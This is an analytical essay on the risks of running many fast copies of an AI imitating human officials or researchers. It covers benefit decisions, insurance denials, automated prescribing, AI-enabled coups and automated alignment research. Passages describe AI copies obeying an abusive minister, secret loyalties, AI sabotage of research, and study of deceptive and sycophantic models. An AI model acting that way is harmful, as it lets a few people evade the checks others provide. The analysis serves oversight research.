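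Even without any delay, a system that matches human outputs one at a time can fail to match a human sequence of outputs. In the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?*, Wei Dai notes that Cohen's system could use a different model of the people it imitates at each step. If one model assumes good weather and another assumes bad weather, someone who asks about the weather twice may get two different answers. Each answer has the right probability, but no person would give both. Cohen replies that the system can sample consecutive actions together, but admits that this doesn't fully solve the problem when a human choice comes between them.

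The officer also acts before she knows all the results. If replies take five working days, she has about 200 decisions outstanding at any time, because

decisions outstanding = throughput × time until results arrive

The imitator, at 40,000 claims a day, has 200,000 outstanding.

### A sound rule applied too often

Speed alone can turn a good rule into a harmful one. Let x(t) be the error at step *t*, such as the amount by which an office is overspending. At each step someone corrects a fraction *k* of the error in the latest figures, which are *d* steps old:

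x(t+1) = x(t) − k · x(t−d)

The error dies out only if

0 < k < 2cos(dπ / (2d+1))

The condition goes back to *A note on difference-delay equations* (Levin and May, 1976), published in a journal of population biology, a field where growth can depend on how crowded a population was some time ago. *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0* (Matsunaga, 1999) also credits a later paper by Kuruklis and proves a more general version. Substituting x(t) = λᵗ turns the equation into λ^(d+1) − λ^d + k = 0, and errors die out if every solution λ has a size below 1. For small positive *k* they all do. As *k* grows, the first pair of solutions to reach size 1 does so exactly at the limit.

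Suppose the officer manages a hardship fund with a budget of $1 million a week, and the fund has been overspending by $100,000 a week for some time. Each week she cuts spending by half the excess in the previous week's figures. Here *k* is 0.5, *d* is 1 and the limit is 1, so her rule is stable. An imitator then applies the same rule ten times a week, while the figures are still a week old. This raises *d* to 10 and lowers the limit to about 0.15, so the rule is unstable because its *k* of 0.5 is more than three times the limit.

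| Spending above or below budget, in thousands of dollars a week | Officer, one correction a week | Imitator, ten corrections a week |
|---|---|---|
| Start | +100 | +100 |
| After one week | +50 | −400 |
| After two weeks | 0 | +225 |
| After three weeks | −25 | +1,850 |

The imitator's first cut reduces the overspending from $100,000 a week to $50,000, and its second, half a day later, eliminates it. The imitator should stop there, but the latest figures still show the original excess, so it keeps cutting by $50,000 each time. By the time the figures include its first cut, the fund is paying out $450,000 a week less than its budget. The imitator makes 12 cuts in a row, then 16 increases, and by the end of the third week the fund is spending nearly three times its budget. In the fourth week, the rule would require negative payments. The officer's error, meanwhile, shrinks by three-quarters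 every four weeks.

For long delays the limit is close to π/(2d+1), so the total correction ordered during one delay, k × d, has to stay below about 1.6. The imitator's total is 5. The imitator would be safe if it corrected a twentieth of the excess each time instead of half. Acting faster is an advantage when the information speeds up too. If the imitator's figures were only half a day old, d would be 1 again, so it could keep the original rule and the error would shrink to a quarter in two days instead of four weeks.

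The limit can also be lower when two quantities are linked, as when a cut in rent grants leads people to apply for food grants. By Matsunaga's theorem, if each correction is 30 degrees off the right direction, the limit is about 0.68 for the officer and 0.10 for the imitator.

A sensible person wouldn't cut spending ten times because of the same figures, and neither would an accurate imitator that remembered its earlier cuts. The trouble arises if the office starts a fresh copy every half-day, gives it the latest figures, and asks what correction to make. Each copy then recommends the correction the officer would make once a week.

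The program behind the large E-Mini sale on the day of the 2010 flash crash also acted on slightly old figures that its own actions had changed. Its 9% target applied to the trading volume of the previous minute, according to The Trade's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun*, and that volume included its own sales. If each contract it sold led to *r* trades in the next minute, and other trading stayed at *V* contracts a minute, its sales would settle at

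0.09 · V / (1 − 0.09 · r)

If *r* is 1, that is about 10% of *V*. If *r* is 5, as when fast traders pass the same contract around, it is about 16%, and if *r* is above 11, sales would grow every minute without limit. These values of *r* are only illustrations, but the program sold about ten times as fast as the same fund had in its earlier five-hour sale. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that not everyone in the industry accepted the regulators' explanation of the crash, so it is safer to treat the program as an example of the loop than as proof of how much damage the loop did.

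### Decisions that change the people being judged

A hostel that fills up recovers when families leave, but an office's decisions may permanently change the people they affect. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. In their example, a bank expects a borrower to default and charges him a high interest rate, which makes him more likely to default. Ordinary machine learning assumes that cases come from a fixed distribution D. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), the distribution that results when an institution makes decisions using a model with settings θ. A model that was accurate on cases from before it was used can therefore be inaccurate on the cases that result from its use.

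Suppose 10% of a group of borrowers would default at the normal interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds 0.3 points to the real risk. The bank predicts 10%, and 13% default. After retraining the model on the new data, it predicts 13%, and 13.9% default. If the bank keeps retraining, the predictions settle at 10/(1 − 0.3), or 14.3%. They are then correct, although the bank's interest rates cause 30% of the defaults. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected at those points never contradict the model.

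Retraining doesn't always settle on a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the cases respond weakly enough to changes in the model, given some conditions on how errors are scored. In one of their examples it never settles, because the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts a half or more and 1 whenever it predicts less, so the retrained predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever. A traffic service could end up like this if every driver avoided the road it described as busy. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, finds that if part of the pattern in the data stays the same whatever the model does, retraining with suitable mathematical restraints moves quickly towards that part, however strong the model's influence. This helps a system that goes through many rounds, but it can still misjudge people in the early ones.

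A prediction that nobody sees or acts on changes nothing, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) seems to go too far in claiming that performative predictions occur whenever a model's prediction concerns people. The size of the effect also depends on how many people act on the prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a traffic service with millions of users can shape traffic, while a smaller competitor has less effect, and that the best prediction for the two can differ widely. Scale also matters for an imitator, although it predicts a person's decisions instead of outcomes. A dispatcher is right to send one driver down a quiet side street, but an imitator that made the same decision for 4,000 drivers would block the street.

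In the benefits office, the imitator's reach gives applicants more to gain by cheating. Suppose the officer approves any claim that comes with a letter from an employer. Of every 1,000 claims, 900 are genuine and 100 are false, and 810 of the genuine ones and 8 of the false ones include a letter. About 1% of the claims she approves on this basis are false. She is one of a thousand officers, so an applicant who learned of her habit would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting her. Once the imitator decides every claim, learning the habit is well worth the effort. If 80 of the false claims now include a letter, 9% of the approvals are false, even though the imitator treats every file exactly as she would.

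The credit-scoring simulation by Perdomo and colleagues relies on the same mechanism. Their simulated loan applicants change things a bank looks at, such as how many credit lines they have open, without becoming any more likely to repay. An applicant who can go elsewhere has less reason to do this. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) measures a firm's power by how much its most influential available action would change its users' data on average. In the paper's theoretical model, two firms offering perfect substitutes have no power, while a monopoly, which a benefits office usually is, has the most.

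People may also change their behavior just because they think a machine is judging them, however many judgments it makes. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (2025), a paper by Jonas Görgen, Emanuel de Bellis and Anne-Kathrin Klesse, covers twelve studies with over 13,000 participants, according to the University of St.Gallen. People who believed that an AI was assessing them emphasized their analytical side and played down their emotions and intuition. In a simulation that PsyPost (2026) describes, more than a quarter of those who met a strict cutoff for analytical ability when assessed by an AI would have missed it when assessed by a human.

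This clearly breaches the fairness condition, because the same assessment has different effects depending on who people think is making it. But the shift disappeared when the researchers asked participants to imagine an AI that understood feelings. Telling applicants that the system imitates a particular person's judgment might therefore reduce the problem. Applicants who distrust the system would still give distorted answers, however, even if it copied that person's judgment accurately.

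### Cases the person never saw

Researchers call this kind of change in a learner's cases covariate shift and usually trace it to the learner's own small errors, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) does. In the benefits office, the cases shift without any copying error because the claimants have changed, but the learner faces much the same difficulty. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains that a learner has no prior knowledge of the expert's policy in states it never visited while learning, so without further assumptions it can only act arbitrarily there.

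The usual remedy is to ask the expert what she would do in the situations the learner gets into. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) explains that the total error can then grow in proportion to the number of steps, instead of the square of that number. But answering takes the expert's time. If the imitator flagged only 1% of the day's files as uncertain, the officer would have 400 files to judge, which is ten days' work for her.

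Wei Dai's question about fast imitators led Cohen to give up the idea of copies learning from a textbook, and it raises a further problem. Cohen's system updates its models only when the real people make a choice, and by then those people have seen only a small part of what the imitator has seen. The models that predict their choices best will therefore tend to be models of people who never saw the rest, or forgot it. A system trained this way may learn to disregard most of its own experience.

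Cohen thought it would be enough for people to review the last hundred or so steps, but the imitator in the benefits office completes that many in 72 seconds. Suppose one file in 500 contains the same forged letter, with only the name changed. Eighty of them arrive in a day, but the officer reviewing the last hundred files would almost certainly see nothing odd, because the chance that two or more contain the letter is less than 2%. An imitator that remembered the whole day could spot the repetition long before she would, since processing files at her own pace, she would see such a letter only about once every 12 days. Whether the imitator would act on the repetition depends on how she would respond to 80 forgeries in one day, which has never happened to her.

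### Would an accurate imitator slow down?

The most natural reply is that a person who noticed such things would stop. Cohen says that if the real people would start to suspect they were running on a computer after enough strange observations, an accurate imitation would suspect it too. The same should hold for speed. An officer who found that she had sent 5,000 letters in an hour and received no replies would surely stop and call her manager. An accurate imitator would do the equivalent, so nobody would need to add a separate safety device. This reply is good because it relies only on the accuracy that everyone has already assumed.

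But the imitator can respond only to what is in its history *h*. If a copy receives only one file and the morning's notes, nothing in its history indicates that the morning is unusual. Each of the 200 letters to the hostel could have come from a copy whose history didn't mention the other 199. An operator might leave out this information simply because longer inputs cost more to process, without intending to deceive anyone.

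Telling the copies everything has its own risks. Wei Dai points out that copies who manage other copies would probably realize that they are copies themselves, and asks whether the people they imitate would panic or do something unsafe on learning this about themselves. Cohen considers this a minor worry compared with the usual fears about AI, as long as the system learns from well-adjusted people. He suggests checking whether the real people wonder if they are real, or try to take over the world, when the system calls them in to choose. This check is useful but limited, because the real people have good evidence that they aren't copies.

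The imitator must also be able to pause. If the office's software accepts only "approve" or "refuse", the imitator has to pick one even when the person it imitates would have walked down the corridor to ask a question. In the travel-agency example from Cohen and colleagues, all half-million candidate models always answer a client's request, so the learner couldn't learn from them to wait. It can still hand the choice to the woman it imitates, but it does so when the leading models predict different choices, regardless of whether the choice is wise. If they all predict that she would pick the nearer hostel, it sends all 200 families there without asking her.

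Even a clear request to stop has no effect if the operators ignore it. Suppose the officer would pause over a certain file nine times out of ten, and the office's software resubmits any file that comes back without a decision, each time to a copy with no memory of earlier attempts. It will take ten attempts on average to get a decision, and that decision will reflect the one time in ten when she would have been less careful. This can happen without anyone choosing to overrule a warning, because a programmer may mistake an unfinished file for a technical fault.

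It is also uncertain what the officer would do. Two models of her can make the same predictions for every file of her career but different ones about whether she would stop after 5,000 unanswered letters. A cautious learner would ask her, but she could only guess. Like many conscientious people, she might well carry on if her manager had told her to clear the backlog and she trusted his judgment. A perfect imitator of such a person would carry on too, so the fault would not lie in the imitation.

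Limiting how many decisions the imitator can have awaiting replies reduces its speed. If the limit is 200, the same number the officer has outstanding, and replies take five days, the imitator can decide only 40 claims a day, as many as she does. Raising the limit to 2,000 allows 400 a day but puts ten times as many decisions at risk before the first reply arrives. Waiting slows the imitator much less when replies come quickly. If the hostel can say within a minute whether it has a room, an imitator that waits for each answer can place all 200 families in about three hours and 20 minutes. The officer would need 40 hours at 12 minutes a file.

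## Authority, liability and refusal in a person's role

Even if the benefits office made its imitator wait for replies, a letter from the imitator could have different effects from the same letter written by the officer, because her post gives her duties and powers that don't appear in the text.

The law may require an officer to consider the evidence before she signs a letter refusing a family's claim. If the family can show that she never opened the file, a court may cancel the refusal, even if she would have made the same decision after reading it. The family can also appeal, and someone can then ask her how she assessed their payslips. If she ignored them, she may lose her job.

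A post also limits what its holder may do alone. Suppose the officer may pay out up to $10,000 a day in emergency grants without asking her manager, because the office could afford to lose that much before he checks the accounts. If each of a thousand copies has the same limit, together they can pay out $10 million a day. If they all share one limit, they will use it up within minutes, and someone will probably ask the manager to raise it.

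Some effects of holding an official post carry over to an imitator. If an officer records her reasons because a tribunal may question her, an accurate imitator will record them too. But these good habits don't provide compensation for a family harmed by a mistake, or a person for an inquiry to question.

### Denials signed in bulk

People who see a signature assume that someone has checked the document, so they often skip checks of their own. Suppose 2% of the officer's drafts for large grants are wrong, and she stops four out of five of these when she reads the drafts before signing. The bank's clerks could catch just as many, but they don't check signed grants, so 0.4% of the payments are wrong. If software adds her signature without her reading the drafts, 2% are wrong, because the clerks still don't check. Sending the drafts unsigned would be safer, because the clerks would read them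 and only 0.4% of the payments would be wrong.

Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, signed denials without opening patients' files. They did this when the company's PxDx system (short for procedure-to-diagnosis) found that a patient's diagnosis wasn't on the list of illnesses for which Cigna accepted the test or treatment. Over two months in 2022, its doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

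At that rate, the denials took about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per file, they would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full time for the two months. A former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a ..." One medical director denied 121,000 claims.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the reviews denied nobody care because they took place after treatment. It said it was "incorrect" that doctors could reject cases without examining them, but didn't answer detailed questions about the numbers. Alan Muney, the former executive who developed PxDx, defended it as a cheap way to find claims that Cigna had a right to deny.

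He may be right about many of them. ProPublica doesn't give the share of denials that were wrong, and a doctor who had read each file might have signed most of the same letters. But requiring doctors to read each file had also limited how many denials were worth issuing. Former executives said that processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had paid many small bills. Suppose a test costs $200, an ordinary denial costs $300 to process, and 5% of patients appeal and win. Denying the claim saves $190 on average, so the insurer loses $110 if it processes the denial properly but gains nearly $190 if a doctor signs it in bulk.

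Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, even if every appeal succeeded, 950 out of 1,000 wrong denials would stand. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, and an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

The Hospitalist reported that Cigna members later sued the company in California, arguing that it had failed to review claims thoroughly and fairly. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids an insurer's software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may decide whether care is medically necessary, after considering the patient's history and circumstances. Arizona's House Bill 2175, in force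 since mid-2026, requires a medical director to review denials based on medical necessity individually and use independent medical judgment.

An accurate imitator of a conscientious medical director would be much better than PxDx, because it would read the file. California would still forbid it to issue denials, however closely they matched hers. In Cohen and colleagues' terms, the state has deliberately made the environment "unfair" by giving the same letter different legal force depending on who decided to send it. One good reason for this is that a patient can't tell from a letter how much thought went into it. But the law doesn't set a minimum reading time, so a hurried doctor could still sign without much thought. State insurance law also doesn't apply to many self-funded employer health plans.

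### When a letter is not a decision

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian court ruled on the effect of a letter announcing a decision that nobody had made. Pintarich owed tax and interest. A tax officer entered details into a computer system, which generated a letter from a template with an offer to accept a lump sum of about $839,000, including interest. Pintarich paid it. The tax office then told him that it had never agreed to waive the rest of the interest.

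Two of the three judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. Nobody had reached a conclusion about waiving the interest, so the letter was not a decision and did not bind the tax office. If the officer had thought the matter through and then sent the same letter, Pintarich could probably have relied on it.

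Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to change as departments automate their work, and that fairness to the public counts against letting an official disown what his system has sent. His view seems better suited to an office that uses imitators. Under the majority's test, the office could enforce the letters it likes and call the others computer output. Someone who wants to challenge a letter may also find that there is no "decision" to appeal.

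The majority's rule protects public money from typing errors, which matters more when a template goes to thousands of people. A legislature can avoid the problem by passing a law like Australia's social security law, which allows computer programs to make decisions and treats them as the decisions of the department's head. Under such a law, an imitator's letter would bind the department whether or not anything in the machine counts as a mental process.

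### European rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, addresses the absence of a human decision-maker more directly. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, people can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

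Having a person sign a decision doesn't necessarily avoid Article 22. European data protection regulators have said in guidance that a human check must be meaningful, and that the person doing it needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A benefits office whose single reader signed all 40,000 of the imitator's daily drafts would therefore have trouble arguing that she had made the decisions.

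Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers the supervision of high-risk AI systems while they are running. Its aim, quoted in *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025), is to "prevent or minimize the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights" from these systems. Developers must build them so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, notice when they are trusting the output too much, override the output and stop the system. Systems that public authorities use to decide eligibility for benefits count as high-risk.

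Article 14 does not yet bind such an office. Its duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026 and postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month. They now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as benefits decisions, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime. The European Commission proposed looser wording for Article 22 in a separate bill in November 2025.

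Kandikatla and Radeljić cite Ben Green, who argues that people cannot provide the oversight that such policies require, and that the policies can therefore make faulty algorithms look legitimate. He would rather make institutions justify their use of an algorithm. His argument is convincing when applied to the reader who has 0.72 seconds per draft, but less so when applied to someone who sees only a few difficult cases a day and has the power to stop them.

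### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing whether an AI system that agrees with doctors can renew prescriptions without one. In October 2025 the state signed a contract with Doctronic, whose system asks patients about their health and decides whether to renew prescriptions a clinician has already written. The program began around the start of 2026. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the program covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions. The system may not renew controlled substances, start a treatment or change a dose. Each renewal cost $4 at launch, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review).

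The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) includes a proposal from Doctronic, which cites a study in which the AI's treatment plan agreed with a clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The company's two founders are among the study's authors. The study covered 500 urgent-care visits by video or phone, and no prescription renewals. The AI's leading diagnosis differed from the clinician's in 19% of the visits, so many of the treatment plans must have agreed even though the diagnoses didn't. Different illnesses may often need similar treatment, or the study may have counted fairly loose matches as agreement.

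TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports on the pilot's first five months of renewals. Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72 and passed 28 to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the rest. They thought 69% of the referrals were appropriate and the others overcautious. The doctors and the AI therefore agreed on about 85 requests in 100. In another six or seven, the AI would have sent out a prescription that a doctor wanted to look into further.

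These disagreements aren't necessarily dangerous. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, says that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that Doctronic had rated the reported disagreements as moderate risk at most. But the doctors judged each case from what the AI had gathered. If it failed to ask about a new symptom, they might not know about the symptom either, and could agree with a wrong recommendation. A doctor who knows the patient might have asked. Doctronic points out in its proposal, though, that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient, so the usual signature may not reflect much consideration either.

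The contract reduces the doctors' part in stages:

| Stage | What a doctor does |
|---|---|
| First 250 patients | Reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Next 1,000 patients | Reviews every renewal afterwards |
| From then on | Reviews 5–10% of renewals each month |

Finding no serious errors among the first 250 patients would only rule out serious error rates above about 1.2%. In the last stage, the chance that a doctor ever reads a faulty renewal is at most one in ten, and by then the patient may have taken the drug for weeks. Pharmacists provide another check, because they can refer an AI renewal to a doctor. The company must tell them when a renewal came from an AI, so they avoid the problem of the bank clerks, who relied on a meaningless signature.

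Under the contract, the state also promises not to enforce certain licensing and professional-conduct rules against a clinician who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient. It also waives enforcement against Doctronic for renewals that follow the contract. Injured patients can still sue, and Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance that, according to Becker's Hospital Review, holds the AI to the same standard as a physician. But Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, finds the contract unclear about the company's accountability if errors injure patients, TechTarget reports. She also warns that vendors may change a system after it is accepted, without the scrutiny it first received.

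Utah's medical licensing board learned about the AI prescribing program from the news. In a letter that spring, 11 of its members asked the state to stop the program because drugs can have side effects and interact with each other. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that none of the five AI specialists who oversaw the program was a doctor. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania doesn't oppose AI prescribing in principle, but he wants such systems to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, who are trained and tested for years before they get a license.

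In July, Doctronic expected to make renewals fully automatic soon. In October, a doctor still had to approve every recommendation, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news article. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Utah has kept the program but removed two drugs from the list. So after about nine months, the state had not yet let the machine act alone on the basis of the agreement rate.

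The state has meanwhile approved more pilots. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three that the state announced on October 5, including one in which Nolla Health uses AI to prescribe acne treatments. The prescriptions carry a clinician's name although no person writes them, according to HealthDay. Nolla met the licensing board before starting, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, outside evaluators will also examine new proposals. These changes address part of the earlier criticism, because people who don't work for the company will now judge how well its system performs.

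### Liability and appeals without a person

Utah's contract supports a good reply to the whole objection from roles. If a post provides compensation and a right of appeal, institutions can attach both to a machine's decisions. A Canadian tribunal did so without any new law in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after his journey. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's statements. The tribunal disagreed and awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

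A company may be a better defendant than any employee. Even with enough second readers, the imitator sends out 2,000 wrong decisions in ten days. If each one costs a family $1,000, the total is $2 million, which few officers could ever pay. An office that had to pay that sum would have a strong reason to look for the fault. But if only 5% of the families claim compensation, the office owes $100,000, and paying may be cheaper than preventing the mistakes. Appeals also have to change later decisions, which they failed to do under Robodebt.

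Putting a person's name on the machine's output can make matters worse. Kandikatla and Radeljić discuss the "moral crumple zone", in which people near a system take the blame for failures they couldn't control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A second reader who signs every draft could be held responsible for hundreds of wrong decisions a day that she had no time to find. Punishing her would not compensate the families or repair the system.

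### Refusal as a check on power

Laws can require someone to pay damages or hear an appeal, but they cannot as easily replace an employee's willingness to refuse an order. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that this willingness has protected societies from their own leaders. So far, anyone who wanted to seize power has needed soldiers, officials and many others to cooperate, and enough of them could stop the attempt by refusing. If AI systems can do these people's work, a small group may no longer need their cooperation.

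Davidson and colleagues worry about systems that developers make loyal to a leader, systems with secret loyalties, and leaders who have sole access to very capable AI. An imitator that accurately copied an obedient person could cause a similar problem without any special loyalty. Suppose a minister orders the benefits office to refuse every claim from districts that voted against him. If each of a thousand officers independently has a 1% chance of refusing or telling a newspaper, the chance that all of them comply is 0.004%. If the office instead chooses one officer at random and runs a thousand copies that all respond as she would, the chance is 99%, and a minister who can choose whom to copy can make compliance almost certain.

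Independent refusals can help stop an abuse, but they don't always succeed. In August 1991, members of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup in Moscow collapsed within days. In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but other units went in. Still, a leader who needs many people has to worry about what each of them will do and whether they will talk to each other. When a person refuses, someone else must also be found to fill the role, while an operator can immediately replace an AI copy that refuses.

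One response is to copy someone who would refuse. If the officer would never carry out the minister's order, neither would an accurate imitator of her, and the minister would face a thousand refusals instead of a few. Davidson and colleagues propose something similar when they call on developers to train AI systems not to assist coups, and to have others check the systems for secret loyalties. This could be a stronger barrier than human conscience, as long as the minister can't choose another model or retrain this one. It also requires each copy to have enough information to recognize what its work is part of. A minister could split the task into harmless-looking fragments and give one to each copy, and the copies, unlike officers, wouldn't talk to each other and work out the plan.

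Refusal can also obstruct a lawful order. In 2015 Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, refused to issue marriage licenses after the US Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples could marry. A judge jailed her for contempt of court, and her deputies issued the licenses in her absence. If the deputies had all been copies of her, couples would have had to go to another county.

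## Copies of one researcher working at machine speed

In AI safety, these questions matter most for a proposal to copy alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A developer would train an imitator on a trusted group of these researchers, run many copies of it at high speed, and have the copies solve the problem before anyone builds a dangerous AI. These copies would only have to think and write, whereas those in *Just Imitate Humans?* had to police the world. A thousand copies at a hundred times human speed would do about 274 years of one researcher's work every day.

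The usual argument for the plan is that the copies will do no worse than the researchers would have, and may do better because they are faster. Whether that is true depends partly on how the developer gets the research out of the machine.

One way to get a researcher's future work early is to ask a language model to predict what she will publish in 2050. An accurate prediction depends on the world of 2050 as well as on her. If the model predicts that AI will have taken over by then, its best prediction of her paper may be a text that such an AI would write under her name to influence its readers. Asking for next year's papers is much safer, but they will contain less new knowledge. The developer could ask for a prediction that assumes no takeover. But if the model assigns a one-in-a-million probability to a future without one, it may predict that an asteroid has hit the Earth and nobody is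 publishing anything. Prediction therefore helps most when the researchers were likely to succeed anyway.

The other way is to simulate the researcher in a quiet, stable setting where she can work for a long time. This keeps her policy π and deliberately replaces her environment μ. In one variant, she wakes up on the same date again and again, with written notes of all her earlier work but no memory of it. The imitator then stays close to situations it has data about, and the developer can sometimes ask the real researcher whether its predictions are still right, although the notes all come from the simulated researcher.

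A commenter on *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI* describes a bolder version, in which the developer simulates the best alignment researchers "in a box" for a long time, then launches a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, with whatever settings they recommend. The commenter thinks that making the imitator is hard and could fail catastrophically, while the post's author expects it to be the easiest part. But even a perfect imitator would leave a gap in the argument that the copies do no worse than the researchers they imitate, because no researcher has ever thought about a problem for a thousand years without running an experiment and then had the world act on her answer at once.

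### When research is more than text

Research looks safer than deciding benefit claims because it produces only text. Even a thousand wrong theorems harm nobody if nobody acts on them, however fast the copies produce them.

That changes when someone runs the code, adopts a design, or builds later work on the result. The last is easy to overlook because a copy that builds on another copy's paper is still only producing text. Suppose a copy produces ten results, each depending on the one before, and each is 95% likely to be sound if the earlier ones are. The chance that all ten are sound is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For a hundred results, it is about 0.6%. A reviewer who checks only the tenth paper may find nothing wrong, because the mistake may be in an earlier one.

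A researcher who finishes four results a year needs two and a half years to reach the tenth. In that time other people read the first result, try to use it, and complain when it doesn't work. A copy of her working a hundred times as fast reaches the tenth result in nine days.

The copies could check each other's work before building on it. In the table below, half of the researcher's errors are slips she would notice on another day, half are misjudgments she would repeat every time, and whoever finds an error repairs it.

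| Check on each result before the next one builds on it | Chance that a result is unsound | Chance that all ten are sound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 60% |
| Copies of her, who catch every slip and no misjudgment | 2.5% | 78% |
| Other researchers, who catch four errors in five | 1% | 90% |
| Both | 0.5% | 95% |

Rechecking by copies is worth having, and it could take minutes. The other researchers help more, but they work at human speed.

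Shared error has a different effect when several results each support the same conclusion. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) imagine ten papers, each giving evidence that the next AI system is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. If all ten rest on the same false assumption about how AI systems work, all ten fail. A reader who doesn't notice the shared assumption will be far too confident in the conclusion, even though nobody has made a mistake in any single paper.

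### What a field catches

A research field's reliability probably doesn't come from peer review, in which other experts read a paper before publication. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has twice tested its review process by having two separate committees judge the same set of papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun.

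Much of the correction happens later, when people with different ideas and equipment try to use or refute a result. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether. According to Bowkis and colleagues, physicists gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. A thousand fast copies of one physicist who believed in the aether would have written a huge number of papers about it before then. Accurate copies of an open-minded physicist would also have changed their minds after the experiment, but somebody first had to doubt the aether enough to do the experiment, and the apparatus would have taken just as long to build.

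A researcher's colleagues also ask questions she wouldn't have asked. A laboratory that repeats her experiment sets it up slightly differently, and may find that the result depended on a detail she never mentioned. Slow publication gives her time to reconsider. Developers could easily give her copies that time too, but even a thousand copies would include no one who learned the subject from a different teacher or who wants to prove her wrong.

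Errors are harder to correct in fields where hypotheses are hard to test, such as psychology. Bowkis and colleagues think the problem is worse in alignment, because nobody can safely release a powerful AI just to see whether it does harm. They argue that even if the AIs doing the research sabotage nothing, their remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that human reviewers don't notice, because developers train AI systems on human approval. This should apply less to an accurate imitator, whose mistakes would at least be ones a person makes.

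### Automated researchers in 2026

AI systems already do some alignment research, and their mistakes show what happens when machines produce research quickly and in bulk. But these systems don't imitate a particular person, so we can't infer from their mistakes how well an accurate copy of a good researcher would do.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave such work to agents built on Claude Opus 4.8, a language model from Anthropic. They chose ten known faults of language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, and saw the model's scores on three to five tests of the fault. It then posted the result for the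 others to read and tried again. For all ten faults, the model trained with the top-scoring method also did better than the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen.

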